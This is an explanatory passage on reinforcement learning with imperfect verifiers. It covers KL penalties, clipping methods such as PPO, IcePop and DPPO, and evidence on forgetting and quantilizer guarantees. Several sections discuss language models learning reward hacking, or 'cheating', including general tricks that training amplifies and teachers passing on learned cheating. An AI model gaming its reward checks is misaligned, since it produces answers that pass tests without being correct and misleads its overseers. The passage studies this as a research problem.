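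Whether an imperfect check does harm depends partly on how common cheating is at the start of training. In simulations of simple choice problems, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) varied the initial share of hacked responses. At 10%, training improved both reward and correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Real training can also change the proportions of honest and cheating answers that the exact optimum would preserve. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) traces this to the model using the same parameters for every prompt. A trick that works on many prompts can gain from the updates on all of them, while a solution that works for only one problem has no such advantage. Training can therefore favor a general trick over honest answers even if the reference model rarely uses that trick. The paper found that cheating increased with the number of prompts on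 which a trick worked, and that this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

### Limits on each update

Recipes without a KL penalty still restrict training, but they compare the model with something other than a fixed reference model.

| Method | What it compares | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The trained model and a fixed reference model | Charges for total drift |
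| Clipping, as in PPO | The trained model and the recent version that wrote the answers | Stops rewarding further change in a token's probability beyond a set range |
| IcePop, in GLM-5 | The same model in the training program and the text-generating program | Ignores tokens whose probability ratio is outside a set range |
| DPPO, in TMax | The model being trained and the model that wrote the answers | Ignores tokens whose probability differs too much |

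After each round, the new model writes the next answers and becomes the new point of comparison. Small permitted changes can therefore accumulate, as they do when a developer keeps replacing the reference model. GLM-5's clipping range lets a token's probability rise by 28% before the incentive to raise it further disappears. If every update raised the probability by the full 28%, 84 updates could turn a one-in-a-billion token into a near certainty, and TMax's standard runs have 500 updates.

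The newer methods are also more lenient toward rare tokens than a ratio cap is. DPPO uses an approximation of total variation, which for a single token is the difference between its two probabilities. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the ratio is 10,000 but the difference is less than 0.01. Lambert considers this leniency an advantage because ratios for rare tokens are very large and noisy and can destabilize training. But Taylor's guarantee depends on limiting those ratios.

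Developers can still measure total drift without penalizing it. Lambert describes a healthy training run with β = 0 in which the KL divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated while the reward increased. A very large KL divergence usually indicates a programming error or a broken model.

### Why reinforcement learning may stay close anyway

Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning often changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. This improved performance on each new task with little loss of earlier skills, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance only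 with a greater loss.

The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments. Both figures use the divergence averaged over the original model's answers, which is the opposite direction from the KL penalty. In the image experiment, the divergence in the penalty's direction explained 93%, while measures of how much the network's parameters had changed explained at most 58%.

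Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, while supervised examples can pull the model toward a distant distribution. Two tests support this explanation. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's behavior preserved them even better.

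They also prove that, under certain conditions, training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the policy closest to the original model among those that always pass. If the model can represent every distribution, that policy is the original model conditioned on passing, which is a quantilizer. In this ideal case, reinforcement learning would keep Taylor's guarantee without any penalty.

The proof treats training as repeatedly filtering the model's answers and refitting the model to those that pass. Ordinary gradient steps can produce a different final model. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 20% and 10% and a wrong answer 70% of the time, and training adjusts a separate score for each answer. Filtering and refitting would keep the correct answers at a ratio of 2 to 1. Exact gradient steps raise the score of the likelier correct answer faster, and by the time the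 model is right 98% of the time, the ratio is 11 to 1. With further training, the less likely correct answer disappears.

With β = 0, the objective does not refer to the original model, as Dymetman points out, so nothing in it corrects a departure from that model. Even the closest policy that always passes can be far from the original model if that model rarely passes. The forgetting experiments measured general skills, so they provide little evidence about rare harmful acts.

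Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models. They also did not test training on answers from older versions of the model, which is common for agents. Evidence from such training is mixed. TMax's nine-billion-parameter model, trained on terminal tasks without a penalty, also improved on competition mathematics, from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly by learning to use the terminal for geometry problems. However, GLM-5's developers report that training for one objective after another can gradually erode earlier skills.

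To recover those skills, they added a final stage in which the model writes answers and earlier versions of it act as teachers. Instead of a reward, each token receives the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the teacher to its probability under the model being trained. Maximizing the average of these values minimizes the KL divergence from the teacher, taken in the same direction as in the KL penalty. This brings back a KL term at the end of training, but some of the teachers have already been through reinforcement learning, so staying close to them also preserves any cheating they learned there.
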